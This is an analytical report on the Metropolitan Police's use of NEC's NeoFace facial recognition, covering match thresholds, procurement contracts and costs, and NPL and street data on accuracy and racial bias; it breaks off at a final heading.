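# NEC's NeoFace and the Metropolitan Police: contracts, accuracy tests and disclosure

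## What NEC supplies and how the software decides on a match

The Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), London's main police force, uses facial recognition software called NeoFace to find wanted people in crowds and identify faces in stored images. NEC, a Japanese technology company, makes the software and sells it in Britain through a subsidiary, NEC Software Solutions UK. In live use, cameras film passers-by at one spot in the street, and the software compares each face with a watchlist, a set of images of wanted or sought people that officers load for that deployment alone. When a face's similarity to one on the list reaches a set threshold, officers get an alert and decide whether to stop the person. The police can change this threshold, and the software's accuracy and racial bias both depend on it.

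The subsidiary began as Northgate Public Services, a British firm founded in 1969 that wrote software for public bodies. NEC (2018) announced that it was buying Northgate from the private equity group Cinven for £475 million. In July 2021 NEC (2021) renamed it NEC Software Solutions UK and kept it as a separate, wholly owned company. By then 16 police forces, which employed more than 60% of the UK's officers, had chosen its Connect software for their everyday work, so NEC's role in British policing extended well beyond facial recognition. Papers from before July 2021 refer to the company as Northgate. NEC sells the live product as NeoFace Watch, which is also loosely called "NeoFace Live".

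The Met also uses NEC's software for retrospective facial recognition, which means comparing a stored image of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone, with a police image database. Staff ran 7,745 of these searches in the first half of 2025 and passed 3,147 possible identifications to investigating officers, according to the Met's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* for the searches, an assessment the law requires for high-risk uses of personal data.

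A handheld version, which lets an officer photograph someone and search the picture on the spot, reached London's streets in November 2026. The Metropolitan Police announced that 100 officers were trying it out, according to a response from Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group that opposes the technology. On its website, the Met describes the trial as a six-month proof of concept but does not name a supplier. In the trade press, Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces*, published in February 2026, says the app runs on NeoFace. This is probably right, since South Wales Police already uses NeoFace for handheld searches, but neither the Met nor NEC has clearly confirmed it.

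### From camera frame to alert

Before anyone walks past the camera, officers assemble the watchlist, carry it to the van on an encrypted USB stick and load it into the software. NeoFace then turns each image into a template, a set of numbers that represents the features of the face. Surrey and Sussex Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* describes this process for the two forces, which are south of London and have put NeoFace in their own vans. The software in the vans is standalone, with no link to the police network and no remote access for NEC.

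Suppose a man now walks down Oxford Street towards the van. He enters the zone of recognition, the space in front of the camera where distance, angle and light are good enough for the software to work. A component called the face detector finds the faces in each frame of video. Officers need an answer within seconds, while the man is still nearby. When the street is full, the system may therefore have to limit the number of faces it processes in each frame, or skip frames, according to *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023). Tony Mansfield wrote the study for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, which tested NeoFace in 2022 for the Met and South Wales Police.

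If the man's face is large and clear enough, the software makes a template of it and compares this with every template on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score between 0 and 1. The software considers only the best match and sends an alert if its score exceeds the face-match threshold, which was 0.6 by default in the version that NPL tested. The score measures how close the two templates are on NEC's scale, so 0.65 does not mean a 65% chance that the man is the person on the list. Mansfield found that two still photographs of the same person typically scored between 0.7 and 0.8. A pair of identical twins also scored in that range when compared with each other.

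When no score passes the threshold, the system deletes the man's template immediately, and he will probably never know that it existed. When a score does pass, an operator reviews the alert and officers decide whether to approach him. NPL's test setup ignored a second alert for the same person within 30 seconds, so one walk past the camera could not count as several matches. Under the Met's early rules for live use, officers had to delete alert data within 31 days unless an investigation or complaint required it, and wipe the USB stick within 24 hours of the deployment.

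Retrospective searches use the same matching algorithm, but without the threshold that filters out weaker matches on the street. The software ranks the images in the database by similarity and returns the closest ones, so it can return candidates even when the person is not in the database. A trained user has to judge whether any candidate is the right person.

### Hit rate, false alert rate and the threshold

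Two measures describe how well live recognition works. The hit rate (NPL's "True Positive Identification Rate") is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that the software correctly recognises. The false alert rate (NPL's "False Positive Identification Rate") is the share of passes by people *not* on the watchlist that produce an alert. Both count passes, so a person who walks by three times counts three times. Neither includes people whose faces the camera never sees. NPL told its volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached, but many pedestrians do.

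A hypothetical example shows why one setting changes both numbers. Suppose ten people on a watchlist each walk past a camera once, and their best scores are 0.58, 0.61, 0.63, 0.66, 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.77, 0.79 and 0.81. Another 10,000 people who are not on the list also walk past. Nearly all of them score far too low to matter, but four resemble someone on the list and score 0.57, 0.59, 0.61 and 0.63.

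| Threshold | Correct alerts | Hit rate | False alerts | False alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 4 of 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.60 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 2 of 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.64 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 of 10,000 | none |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 removes both remaining false alerts. It also misses two wanted people, because their scores of 0.61 and 0.63 were no higher than those of the two strangers. The software uses only the score, so it cannot distinguish a wanted person who scores 0.63 from a stranger with the same score.

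Real scores overlap in the same way. In NPL's searches of still images, the highest score between two different people, excluding the twins, was 0.653. In thirteen searches for people who were in the database, the correct image scored lower than that. Reflections in glasses and shadows over the eyes were typical causes of these low scores. Mansfield concluded that no fixed threshold would accept every true match and reject every false one.

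Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding which mistakes to accept, and forces can choose differently. Surrey and Sussex Police set theirs at 0.64 and credited NPL with finding that to be the best setting. NPL recommended 0.6 or above, so 0.64 fits its advice but was the two forces' own choice. Their setting doesn't show what threshold the Met uses now.

### Other settings, and the size of the watchlist

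The threshold applies only to faces that have already passed several filters. Two of these use proprietary NEC measures: a reliability score for whether the software has found a usable face, and a frontal score for how directly the face points at the camera. A minimum distance between the centres of the eyes, measured in pixels, screens out faces that are too small or too far away. Strict filters leave good images, which match more accurately, but some people then pass the camera without being compared at all. Loosening the filters lets through more faces, including more poor images, and gives the computer more work, so it may process fewer frames in the time available.

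At the London sites, Mansfield first ran the footage with a reliability setting of 0.80 and a frontal setting of 0.4, then lowered them to 0.75 and 0.35. The face-match threshold stayed at 0.6 throughout. Across all the test footage, the hit rate rose from 85% to 89%, and the false alert rate, against a very large test watchlist, rose from 0.25% to 0.30%. The face-match threshold alone is therefore not enough to predict a deployment's accuracy.

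A breakdown at the Cardiff site also showed how much the settings affect accuracy. The cameras failed on a day when the temperature reached 33°C, and staff installed a replacement without the usual adjustments. Faces in the new footage were smaller and less frontal, and the hit rate dropped. NPL later reran that footage through the same matching algorithm with a minimum eye distance of 40 pixels, compared with 60 in London, and a lower frontal setting, and accuracy returned to its earlier level.

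A longer watchlist produces more false alerts because the software compares every passer-by with every image on the list, and each comparison adds a chance of an accidental resemblance. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is *p* and the list holds *N* images, the chance of at least one false match for each passer-by is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When that chance is small, it is about *N* × *p*, so doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts. The hit rate hardly changes, because the software still compares a wanted person with the same image of them.

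NPL relied on this rule. It tested against about 178,000 images, far more than the Met had ever loaded, to produce enough errors to study. It then divided the false alert rate of 0.30% by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a list of 10,000, which came to about 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000. This method works best if false matches are spread evenly among people, and they may not be. In the still-image searches, one volunteer scored above 0.6 against five different strangers. Somebody like that counts as one false alert per pass on the full list, but a shorter list needs to include only one of the five lookalikes to produce the same alert, so simple division can underestimate the shorter list's false alert rate.

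Poor watchlist images tended to cause more false alerts in earlier deployments. NPL left out roughly 2,000 such images that the software rejected at its default settings, including faces in profile.

### The trials of 2016–2019 and the versions since

Test results apply to the version tested, and the Met has used several. It started with ten trials between 2016 and 2019. *Metropolitan Police Service Privacy Impact Assessment* (Nelson, 2018) covers one of them, at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford on 26 July 2018. In a case study of the trials, NEC Software Solutions calls the product NeoFace Watch and says the watchlists ranged from 42 images to more than 2,400. The company also reports that police acted on nine alerts and that 30% of these actions led to an arrest, "including four in connection with serious crimes". Those figures cannot all be right, since 30% of nine is fewer than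 three arrests.

Better figures for the software of that period come from an evaluation that NPL and the Met published in 2020. Mansfield summarised the hit rate as about 72% and the false alert rate as about 1 in 1,000, averaged over four deployments with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images. These figures describe older software and cover only some of the trials.

University of Essex researchers who had access to six of the trials found that only 8 of 42 matches were correct, according to Thompson (2019) in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. The Met had commissioned the research but attacked its findings. The researchers had thanked those involved in the trial for their openness in the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project's *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report 2*.

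A false alert rate of 1 in 1,000 and a record of 8 correct matches in 42 can both be true. The false alert rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of people who walked past, while the Essex figure is the share of matches that were correct. Wanted people are rare in any crowd, so false alerts can outnumber correct ones even when the false alert rate is low. If 10,000 people who are not on the watchlist and three who are walked past, the software would, at the trial-era rates, produce about ten false alerts and two correct ones, so only about one alert in six would be right.

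Biometric Update's *Met Police deploy NEC facial biometrics across London* reported that the Met moved from trials to operational use in January 2020, again with NEC's technology. The force named the algorithm as M30 that year. The Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* for live recognition, in an edition apparently from early 2020, cited praise from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that compares such algorithms. NIST had called "NEC-3", its label for an NEC algorithm, "on many measures, the most accurate we have evaluated". This was evidence that the algorithm was strong, but NIST had not tested it with the Met's cameras, settings and crowds.

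In fieldwork in the summer of 2022, NPL tested Neoface V4 with a face detector called HD5, the version the Met and South Wales Police were then using. It performed much better than the software in the trials.

Whether the Met still runs that version is less certain. An assessment by Surrey and Sussex Police that was online in June 2026 said the Met "currently" used HD5, but the sentence follows NPL's 2023 wording so closely that it may just repeat it. In November 2026, the Met's own website also described NPL's report as an analysis of the algorithm it "currently" used. That page still promised updated documents on live recognition "by March 2026", so its description of the algorithm may also be out of date.

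## How NEC won the contracts and what they cost

The Met buys NEC's software separately for retrospective searches and for live use. Public records show a 2021 competition for the retrospective system and a project budget that had reached £5.193 million by the end of 2023. The Met has not published what it now pays for the live system, and there is no known record of a competition for it.

### The 2021 competition for retrospective searches

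The deputy mayor for policing, at the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), must approve any business case or tender worth £500,000 or more. MOPAC's *Retrospective Facial Recognition System* (2021) contains two of these approvals. Decision PCD 915, signed on 27 January 2021, let the Met look for a supplier through CDW, a company that resells other firms' software. CDW had a framework agreement with a police purchasing unit in the East Midlands. A framework fixes the general terms in advance, so the forces it names can buy without running a full public tender each time.

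The framework would also have let the Met pick a supplier without a competition. According to the confidential part of PCD 915, the Met chose a competition to get value for money and to reduce the risk of a challenge, including from suppliers that lost out. MOPAC has since released that part with redactions, also under the title *Retrospective Facial Recognition System*.

By then the Met had spent three years trying out products. It ran some of them on the same ten source images and found that the technology could be more than 90% accurate with good pictures. But the products used different thresholds, so the results weren't a fair comparison. The products' names are redacted, and it is unclear whether NEC's product was among them.

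The Met issued its requirements on 5 February 2021 and gave suppliers six weeks to reply. It invited three companies and received two bids. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 30%, which the Met considered a balance between technical excellence and value for money. Some questions were pass or fail, including one on whether the Met could use the product and still meet the public sector equality duty, a legal duty to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

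Northgate, as NEC's subsidiary was then known, won the contract against only one other bidder. MOPAC did not name that bidder or publish the scores. It justified the choice by citing the algorithm's results in US tests and the Met's familiarity with the algorithm from earlier checks. It was reasonable to value that familiarity, but doing so may have favoured the company that already supplied the live system.

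### Two prices for the same system

The deputy mayor signed PCD 1008 on 19 August 2021, approving the choice of Northgate and spending of up to £3.084 million. The contract would run for two years, with two optional one-year extensions. The Met awarded the contract four days later, and the notice on the government's contracts website, Contracts Finder (2021), gives a value of only £1,266,797.

The figures differ because the notice covers only licences, support and maintenance over the full four years. MOPAC's £3.084 million was a ceiling for the whole project, which also included installation, annual running costs and an allowance for risk. The licence contract accounts for about 41% of the approved sum. MOPAC put the breakdown of the other £1.82 million in a confidential annex.

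The notice is also easy to miss, because it lists CDW as the supplier and mentions neither Northgate nor NEC. CDW held the contract with the Met, and Northgate had to accept CDW's terms. There is no public record of how much of the £1,266,797 CDW passed on. The notice and MOPAC's paper almost certainly describe the same purchase, because the product, reseller and contract length all match, although the reference numbers and bid deadlines differ.

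### The software did not fit the Met's systems

The new system was supposed to go live between January and March 2022. In December 2023 it was still unfinished, and the Met asked for another £3.242 million. MOPAC's *Retrospective Facial Recognition (RFR)* (2023), decision PCD 1531, approved the money and moved the expected completion date to early 2024, two years later than planned.

MOPAC blamed an "unforeseen incompatibility" between the software in the contract and the Met's technical environment and requirements. NEC and other companies had to do extra work to fix it. The Met also wanted a basic version that officers could use before the full system was ready, which added cost and complexity.

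The new £3.242 million raised total project funding from £1.951 million to £5.193 million, about 2.7 times the earlier figure. It was added to the £1.951 million that MOPAC counted as "approved to date", not to the £3.084 million ceiling from 2021. The "approved to date" figure is lower than that ceiling, perhaps because it leaves out running costs in later years, but MOPAC did not explain the difference.

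Some of the increase paid other suppliers for infrastructure and related services under existing Met contracts. NEC's share is confidential, though the law on changing contracts gives a rough idea of its upper limit.

### How the Met avoided a new competition

A public body that wants to add a lot of work to a contract must normally hold a new competition. Regulation 72 of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015 allows an exception if the extra services have become necessary and changing supplier is impractical for technical or economic reasons. Changing supplier must also be likely to cause significant inconvenience or substantial duplication of costs, and the price cannot rise by more than 50% of the original contract's value. A buyer can use the exception more than once, with the 50% cap applying to each increase, as long as it isn't doing so to avoid the rules.

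MOPAC approved two increases on this basis. One paid for making NEC's product, Reveal, work with the Met's standard technology. The other paid for configuring and testing Reveal afterwards, and for the costs NEC incurred because of the longer timetable and the early version.

If the original value was the £1,266,797 in the published notice, each increase could be worth at most about £633,000, and the two together could at most double the contract. In that case, roughly £2 million of the £3.242 million must have paid for something other than these changes to NEC's contract.

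One objection is that the Met knew about both pieces of work at the same time, so splitting them let it spend up to twice the cap. MOPAC replied that the split was genuine because nobody could configure and test Reveal until it worked with the Met's other technology, and the Met did not want to commit to paying for both jobs before it knew the first had succeeded. This is a reasonable commercial argument, and the Met's lawyers gave an assurance that the changes were lawful, but the public cannot check the size of either increase against the cap.

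### How dependent the Met is on NEC

MOPAC also stated that no other supplier could "directly takeover" NEC's work at that stage of the project, so it rated the risk of a legal challenge as very low.

Other companies could also supply software to search police images. One had bid in 2021, and the Met had tried several products before that. But a new supplier could not take over a half-finished installation of NEC's software. By December 2023, leaving NEC would have meant writing off much of the work and starting again, which probably gave NEC a strong position in negotiating the price of the extra work.

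Some of this dependence was avoidable. The Met's earlier trials concentrated on accuracy, ease of use and different policing tasks, according to the redacted annex to PCD 915. The public parts of the annex do not mention testing whether the products would work with the Met's own IT, and the project later had trouble with that integration.

The need to test for bias also makes it harder for the Met to replace NEC. The Met has to understand how any algorithm performs for different groups before relying on it, and in 2023 MOPAC pointed to NPL's study of NEC's software as part of that work. A rival would need comparable evidence, which is a good reason for the Met to be careful about changing supplier.

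The live system should be easier to replace than the one for retrospective searches. If the software in the Met's vans is standalone, as it is in Surrey and Sussex, a new supplier would have far less to connect.

NEC also supplies the Met's system for cases, custody, intelligence and investigations. The contract had an awarded value of £44.1 million, according to *MiPS Met Integrated Policing system*, from the procurement database Tussell. That is more than eight times the budget of the retrospective project. The contract makes NEC one of the companies the Met depends on for its daily work, though it doesn't make the facial recognition software any harder to replace.

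The original licence contract ended on 30 August 2025. That date included both optional years, so the Met needed a new agreement or a further change to the old one to keep the software. No notice of either has been found. The Met may have bought the software again through a reseller, in which case NEC's name might not appear on the notice, or PCD 1531 may have led to a later end date. The current contract's supplier of record, price and length are unknown.

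### What the Met pays for live recognition

The Metropolitan Police confirmed in reply to a freedom of information request that Axis supplies the cameras for NEC's live system. In another reply, the force released details of its NeoFace Watch contracts but withheld their values, saying that publication would harm future procurement.

The only cost figures available are old. The Metropolitan Police (2019) estimated that software and hardware had cost £200,000 between August 2016 and November 2018, when it ran most of its trials. The government gave a later figure of £240,000 in answer to a House of Lords question, but the website Parallel Parliament reproduces the answer without a date. Neither figure includes officers' time, and the Met told the government that it had no record of staffing or preparation costs.

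We can infer little from these sums about what the Met has spent since regular use began in 2020. Garbett (2026), a Green member of the London Assembly, criticised the Met in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* for claiming that the technology improves public safety without disclosing its true cost. The criticism is fair, because arrest numbers alone cannot show whether the same money and officers would have achieved more elsewhere.

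It is also unclear how the Met chose NEC for live use. There is no known tender, framework purchase or MOPAC approval for the live software. Individual purchases may have fallen below the £500,000 threshold for the deputy mayor's approval, and the £240,000 total from the trials is consistent with that. This is only a guess, and it would not explain why there is no known tender notice for any contract large enough to need one.

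MOPAC has intervened when it thought the Met had not held a proper competition. In May 2026 it stopped a proposed £50 million contract with Palantir, a US data company, over what it called a "clear and serious breach" of procurement rules, as Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026) reported. The Met still got another year of Palantir's existing pilot while it ran an open competition.

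### The national framework and what other forces pay

Since April 2025, police forces have had a simpler way to buy live facial recognition. BlueLight Commercial, which buys goods and services for the police, set up a national framework after an open competition that drew 13 tenders. It chose NEC, Digital Barriers and Bedroq, scoring bids 65% on quality and 35% on price, according to Find Tender's *BLC0168* (2025). The framework runs until 31 March 2029, and Contracts Finder (2025) values it at between £0 and £20 million. The upper figure is a limit on all forces' combined purchases, not a record of spending.

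NEC soon won several contracts through it. Contracts Finder (2025) shows that Greater Manchester agreed to pay £89,271.96 for software, hardware and support in two vans over five years. West Yorkshire, Surrey, and Thames Valley with Hampshire have identical contracts, and the tender database Stotles lists a fifth for Bedfordshire. The five contracts total £446,359.80 for ten vans, or about £8,900 per van per year.

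NEC Software Solutions announced the same number of vans, ten, and said that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council were funding them. Seven forces host the vans, and any territorial force in England and Wales can borrow them. None of the five contracts is for the Met, and the Met is not known to have bought anything through the framework.

Other forces have paid quite different amounts. Northamptonshire's contract with NEC is worth £240,000 before VAT, according to the Northamptonshire Police, Fire and Crime Commissioner's *Decision Record 600*. Essex chose Digital Barriers for a complete live service valued at £400,000 (Contracts Finder, 2024). British Transport Police bought its equipment from Bedroq (Contracts Finder, 2025).

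| Buyer | Supplier | Purchase | Price | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five contracts for the ten shared vans | NEC | Software, hardware and support for two vans | £89,271.96 | 5 years from July 2025 |
| Northamptonshire | NEC | Live facial recognition | £240,000 | Up to 4 years from February 2026 |
| Essex | Digital Barriers | Complete live service | £400,000 | 3 years from August 2024 |
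| British Transport Police | Bedroq | Live facial recognition equipment | £140,234.40 | 11 months from November 2025 |

The contracts cover different things, so the table cannot show which supplier is cheapest, and estimating the Met's bill from it would be risky. The ten-van price, for example, came from a joint purchase, and the Met may have paid more or less on its own. The contracts do show that forces have alternatives to NEC for live use and that other police bodies publish the kind of figure the Met withholds.

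### Fixed cameras and the West End

The Met is now expanding beyond vans. In October 2024 it received approval to accept £800,000 from the Home Office for a trial of fixed cameras, according to MOPAC's *Home Office Grant Funding Facial Recognition Pilot* (2024). The Met planned to consider cameras it already owned, mobile cameras and new ones. MOPAC did not name a supplier or break down the money.

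The grant was for the financial year 2024/25, but the trial in Croydon ran from October 2025 to March 2026. The Met may have spent the money on equipment and preparation before the financial year ended, or the Home Office may have let it spend the money later. Either way, the £800,000 grant may not equal the cost of the trial.

In Croydon, the Met mounted cameras on street furniture such as lampposts and monitored the pictures remotely, which freed its vans to be used elsewhere. It made 173 arrests in 24 operations. In June 2026 the Met announced in *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* that it would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by December and speed up their introduction across London from 2027.

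The announcement included no price or supplier. NEC is the likely supplier, but this is inferred from the Met's statement that the Croydon system worked in the same way as the vans. It is also unclear who will pay. New West End Company, which represents businesses in the area, said it was exploring "funding opportunities" with the police. It is spending £23 million on security over five years and described facial recognition as an addition to that investment. If businesses pay for cameras, the Met's accounts will show only part of the cost.

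On 4 September 2026, a buyer published *Supply and support of servers* (2026), a notice for servers for a "Live Facial Recognition project", on Find Tender, the government's tender website. The contract could be connected to the West End expansion, given the timing, but the notice doesn't include the buyer, supplier or price. Any of several police forces could have placed the order, and nothing public links it to the Met.

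## Accuracy and racial bias in NPL's test and on the street

Both NPL's test and the Met's own figures support the claim that NeoFace makes few false matches at a high threshold. The people it does wrongly match are mostly Black or Asian. The Met now sets the threshold at 0.64. NPL saw no false alerts at that setting, but the software missed about one in five passes by people on the watchlist.

### Why the Met needed its own test

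Before 2022, the best evidence on NEC's software came from NIST, the US standards institute. British police concluded from NIST's results that they had a high-performing algorithm and wanted to know how it would perform in real operations, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). But NIST had tested a different NEC algorithm from the one the Met used.

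That difference matters most for bias. In a 2019 study of age, sex and race, NIST found that most algorithms worked better for some groups than for others, and that the results depended on the algorithm, its use and the images. A good result for one NEC product therefore did not show that another would work equally well across groups. NIST said it was up to a system's owner "to know their algorithm", in a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

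### How NPL ran the test

NPL used 405 volunteers. Most came from agencies that supply extras, and the rest were police cadets aged 12 to 18. In July and August 2022 they mixed with the crowds at five real deployments (three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff). Most walked past the cameras about ten times, which gave roughly 4,000 passes. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's lanyard after every pass to record who had walked by and when.

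The volunteers were not on the police watchlists. Officers saved the video, and NPL later replayed it through NeoFace using its own watchlists. These contained about 178,000 "filler" images from the Met's custody records, split about equally between Asian, Black and White men and women. NPL added the volunteers' photographs to the watchlists to measure the hit rate. It left them out to measure false alerts, so that any alert for a volunteer had to be wrong. It ignored alerts for members of the public because nobody could check who they were.

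Some test conditions made the software look more accurate. NPL photographed the volunteers within a day or two of filming them, while a wanted person's custody photograph may be years old. Mansfield acknowledged that the study could not measure the effect of ageing. But compression had visibly degraded some of the saved video, which may have lowered the hit rate.

The Met held the Home Office funding for the test and supplied the server, the NeoFace licence and the filler images. NEC wrote a program, to NPL's specification, that ran the still-image searches in bulk. The live results did not depend on this program, because they came from replaying video through NeoFace. NPL could hardly have tested the product without some of this help, and it did the analysis itself. The testing company Ingenium Biometrics and the University of Kent helped with the technical review.

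### What each threshold cost

Mansfield ran the footage at five thresholds. At 0.60 he also tried the more relaxed face detection settings.

| Threshold | Face detection settings | Hit rate | False alert rate, 178,000 images | Estimated rate, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | Default | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% (1 in 1,500) |
| 0.58 | Default | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% (1 in 3,700) |
| 0.60 | Default | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% (1 in 7,000) |
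| 0.60 | Relaxed | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% (1 in 6,000) |
| 0.62 | Default | 82% | 0.05% | Below 0.004% |
| 0.64 | Default | 79% | None seen | Below 0.004% |

"Default" here describes the London footage, since NPL adjusted the settings for Cardiff.

The usually quoted hit rate of 89% comes from the relaxed settings at a threshold of 0.60. The absence of false alerts comes from the default settings at 0.64, where the hit rate was 79%. NPL did not publish a result for the relaxed settings at 0.64. The hit rate might have been a little higher than with the default settings, but the extra faces might have produced some false alerts.

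The last column gives the measured rates scaled down to a list of 10,000, which is the source of the 1 in 6,000 estimate. Madeleine Stone of Big Brother Watch told Computer Weekly that this rate was "nothing to boast about" in big cities. Mansfield estimated that 35,000 people walked towards the cameras on Oxford Street on 14 July 2022, and at that rate about six of them would have set off a false alert.

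The Met's lists have also grown since then. An early edition of the Metropolitan Police's *Equality Impact Assessment* gave the system's capacity as 10,000 images, but in 2026 a typical list has about 18,000. For a list that long, the same calculation gives a false alert rate of about 1 in 3,300, or 11 in the same crowd. So the Met had a strong practical reason, apart from bias, to go above 0.60.

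### Who the software wrongly matched

The next table counts the volunteers whom NeoFace wrongly matched at least once. The last row gives each group's share of all passes, which is roughly the share of those volunteers it would make up if race made no difference.

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 | 33 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.60, default settings | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
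| 0.60, relaxed settings | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of passes | 26% | 29% | 45% | |

At a threshold of 0.56, the system was clearly biased against Black volunteers, who made 29% of the passes but were 22 of the 33 people wrongly matched. Mansfield calculated that chance alone would produce such an imbalance less than 1% of the time. At 0.60 and above he found no statistically significant difference, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one he saw at least 5% of the time.

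That is weak evidence of equal treatment, because with seven cases only a very lopsided split could be statistically significant, and a real bias of moderate size would usually go undetected. NPL made this worse by counting a system as "equitable" whenever the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so a smaller study is more likely to find the software equitable.

The seven cases are also less reassuring than their label makes them sound. White volunteers made 45% of the passes, so if race made no difference, each wrongly matched person had about a 55% chance of not being White. The chance that all seven would be Asian or Black is 0.55 to the seventh power, or about 1.5%. However, this calculation compares White people with everyone else, which was an obvious grouping to choose only after seeing the results. People who search a small table for a striking pattern will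 often find one. Still, the pattern is the same at 0.56 and 0.58, where there are more cases.

Mansfield also used the still-image searches to estimate the false alert rate for a list of 10,000 people with the same ethnic mix as those the Met arrests. At a threshold of 0.60, the estimated rate was between 1 in 4,300 and 1 in 4,700 for Black men, Black women and Asian men, and below 1 in 10,000 for White people and Asian women. These estimates are also based on very few people, including the volunteer who resembled five strangers.

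At a threshold of 0.64, the test produced no false alerts, so there was no bias in them. That is a good result, but 4,000 passes, about the number of people who walk down Oxford Street in an hour on a busy day, is a small sample for a system that scans millions of faces.

### Missed matches and race

Bias can also affect whether the software recognises people who are on the list. At a threshold of 0.60 with relaxed settings, the hit rate was 91% for Asian volunteers, 89% for White volunteers and 86% for Black volunteers. It was lowest for Black women, at 83%, compared with 90% for everyone else. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 5.1% of the time (*p* = 0.051).

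NPL's cut-off was 5%, so it reported the gap as not significant. But a *p*-value of 0.051 is almost as strong as one of 0.049, so this result does not show that the software recognises Black women equally well. It does not prove bias either, because Mansfield compared many groups without correcting for the number of comparisons, and a few results just short of significance are to be expected from that many tests.

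Crowding had a clearer effect. On the busiest day, the software recognised 77% of passes by volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% of passes by taller volunteers, probably because other people blocked the camera's view. Crowding may partly explain the low hit rate for volunteers under 21, since most of them were cadets who came that day.

In the still-image searches, NeoFace put the right person at the top of the list every time, for every group. The photographs were good, though, and the photographers usually retook any that were blurred or showed the person with their eyes shut. Mansfield warned that accuracy might be lower with poorer images, which matters for a force that searches with CCTV stills. The hit rate also doesn't measure what happens in searches for people who aren't in the database. When NPL looked at the wrong candidates that scored 0.56 or more, 11 of the 17 volunteers affected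 were Black and two were White.

### The argument over what NPL proved

Computer Weekly reported that Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on live facial recognition, said in response to the study that the force now knew how to run the software so that it worked equally well for every race and gender. Pete Fussey, who co-wrote the University of Essex report on the Met's trials, has argued that NPL recorded too few false matches to support the Met's claims that its system is free of bias. The Met replies that it uses settings at which NPL found no statistically significant difference between groups.

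Fussey is right about the statistics. The Met can fairly say that raising the threshold removed every false match in the test, and that this protects Black people most because they suffer most of the errors at lower settings. But NPL did not show that the remaining errors were equally shared, because there were none at 0.64 to compare. Testing that would take a much larger sample, which the Met has been collecting on the street.

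### False alerts on the street

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from 6 January to 16 October 2026, all at a threshold of 0.64. The 295 rows total about 4.6 million faces and 2,900 alerts. The Met recorded 17 alerts as false, or about 0.6% of alerts and 1 in 270,000 faces.

This is far better than the software's performance in the trials of 2016–2019, and far better than NPL's figures for a threshold of 0.60 would suggest. With lists of about 18,000 images, those figures imply more than 1,000 false alerts among 4.6 million faces. The higher threshold is probably the main reason for the difference. However, the Met only estimates the number of faces, and some people will have walked past more than once.

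The count of 17 may be a little low. The Met treated about 50 other alerts as correct without confirming them, labelling them "true alerts unconfirmed", and a few rows include alerts not listed as either true or false. Even if all of these were wrong, false alerts would make up less than 3% of the total. Earlier records show that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South West Londoner. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* reported that the Met counted one false alert among more than 470,000 people in that pilot.

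The 2026 record has no column for ethnicity, so the best evidence on race is the Met's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025. The Met counted ten people, eight of them Black, who were wrongly matched among more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Officers did not stop four of the ten, spoke to the others for less than five minutes, and arrested none. The London Assembly has given a figure of 12 false alerts, also out of more than three million faces.

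The Met said that eight out of ten was "based on a very small sample size" and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. The sample is small, but the second claim is hard to accept. If half of the people scanned had been Black, chance would have produced eight or more Black people out of ten about 5% of the time. In the 2021 census no London borough was more than about 27% Black, and at 27% the chance is less than 1 in 1,000. The Met often sends its vans to places with large Black populations, such as Brixton and Peckham, and the people on a high street differ from the people who live nearby. But the crowds would have to be about half Black on average for chance to plausibly explain the imbalance.

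NPL had already found the same pattern at lower thresholds, but the cause is less clear. The algorithm may be worse at telling some Black faces apart, or the watchlist may contain a high proportion of Black people, which would give each Black passer-by more possible lookalikes. Both may be true.

### What nobody can count on the street

No one can work out from the Met's records how many wanted people the software misses, because nothing is recorded when a wanted person walks past and scores too low to trigger an alert, such as 0.62. NPL could count misses only because it knew when each volunteer had walked by.

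The 79% hit rate in NPL's test, at a match threshold of 0.64, is therefore the best guide to how often the software recognises people on the street. If the same rate applied there, the roughly 2,900 alerts in 2026 would mean that people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised more than 700 times. The real number could well be higher, since many people look down at their phones and many watchlist photographs are old. It could be lower if the Met uses relaxed face detection settings or a newer version of the software. Nobody can tell from the street record, either, whether the software misses Black women more often than other people.

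### How a rival did on the same test

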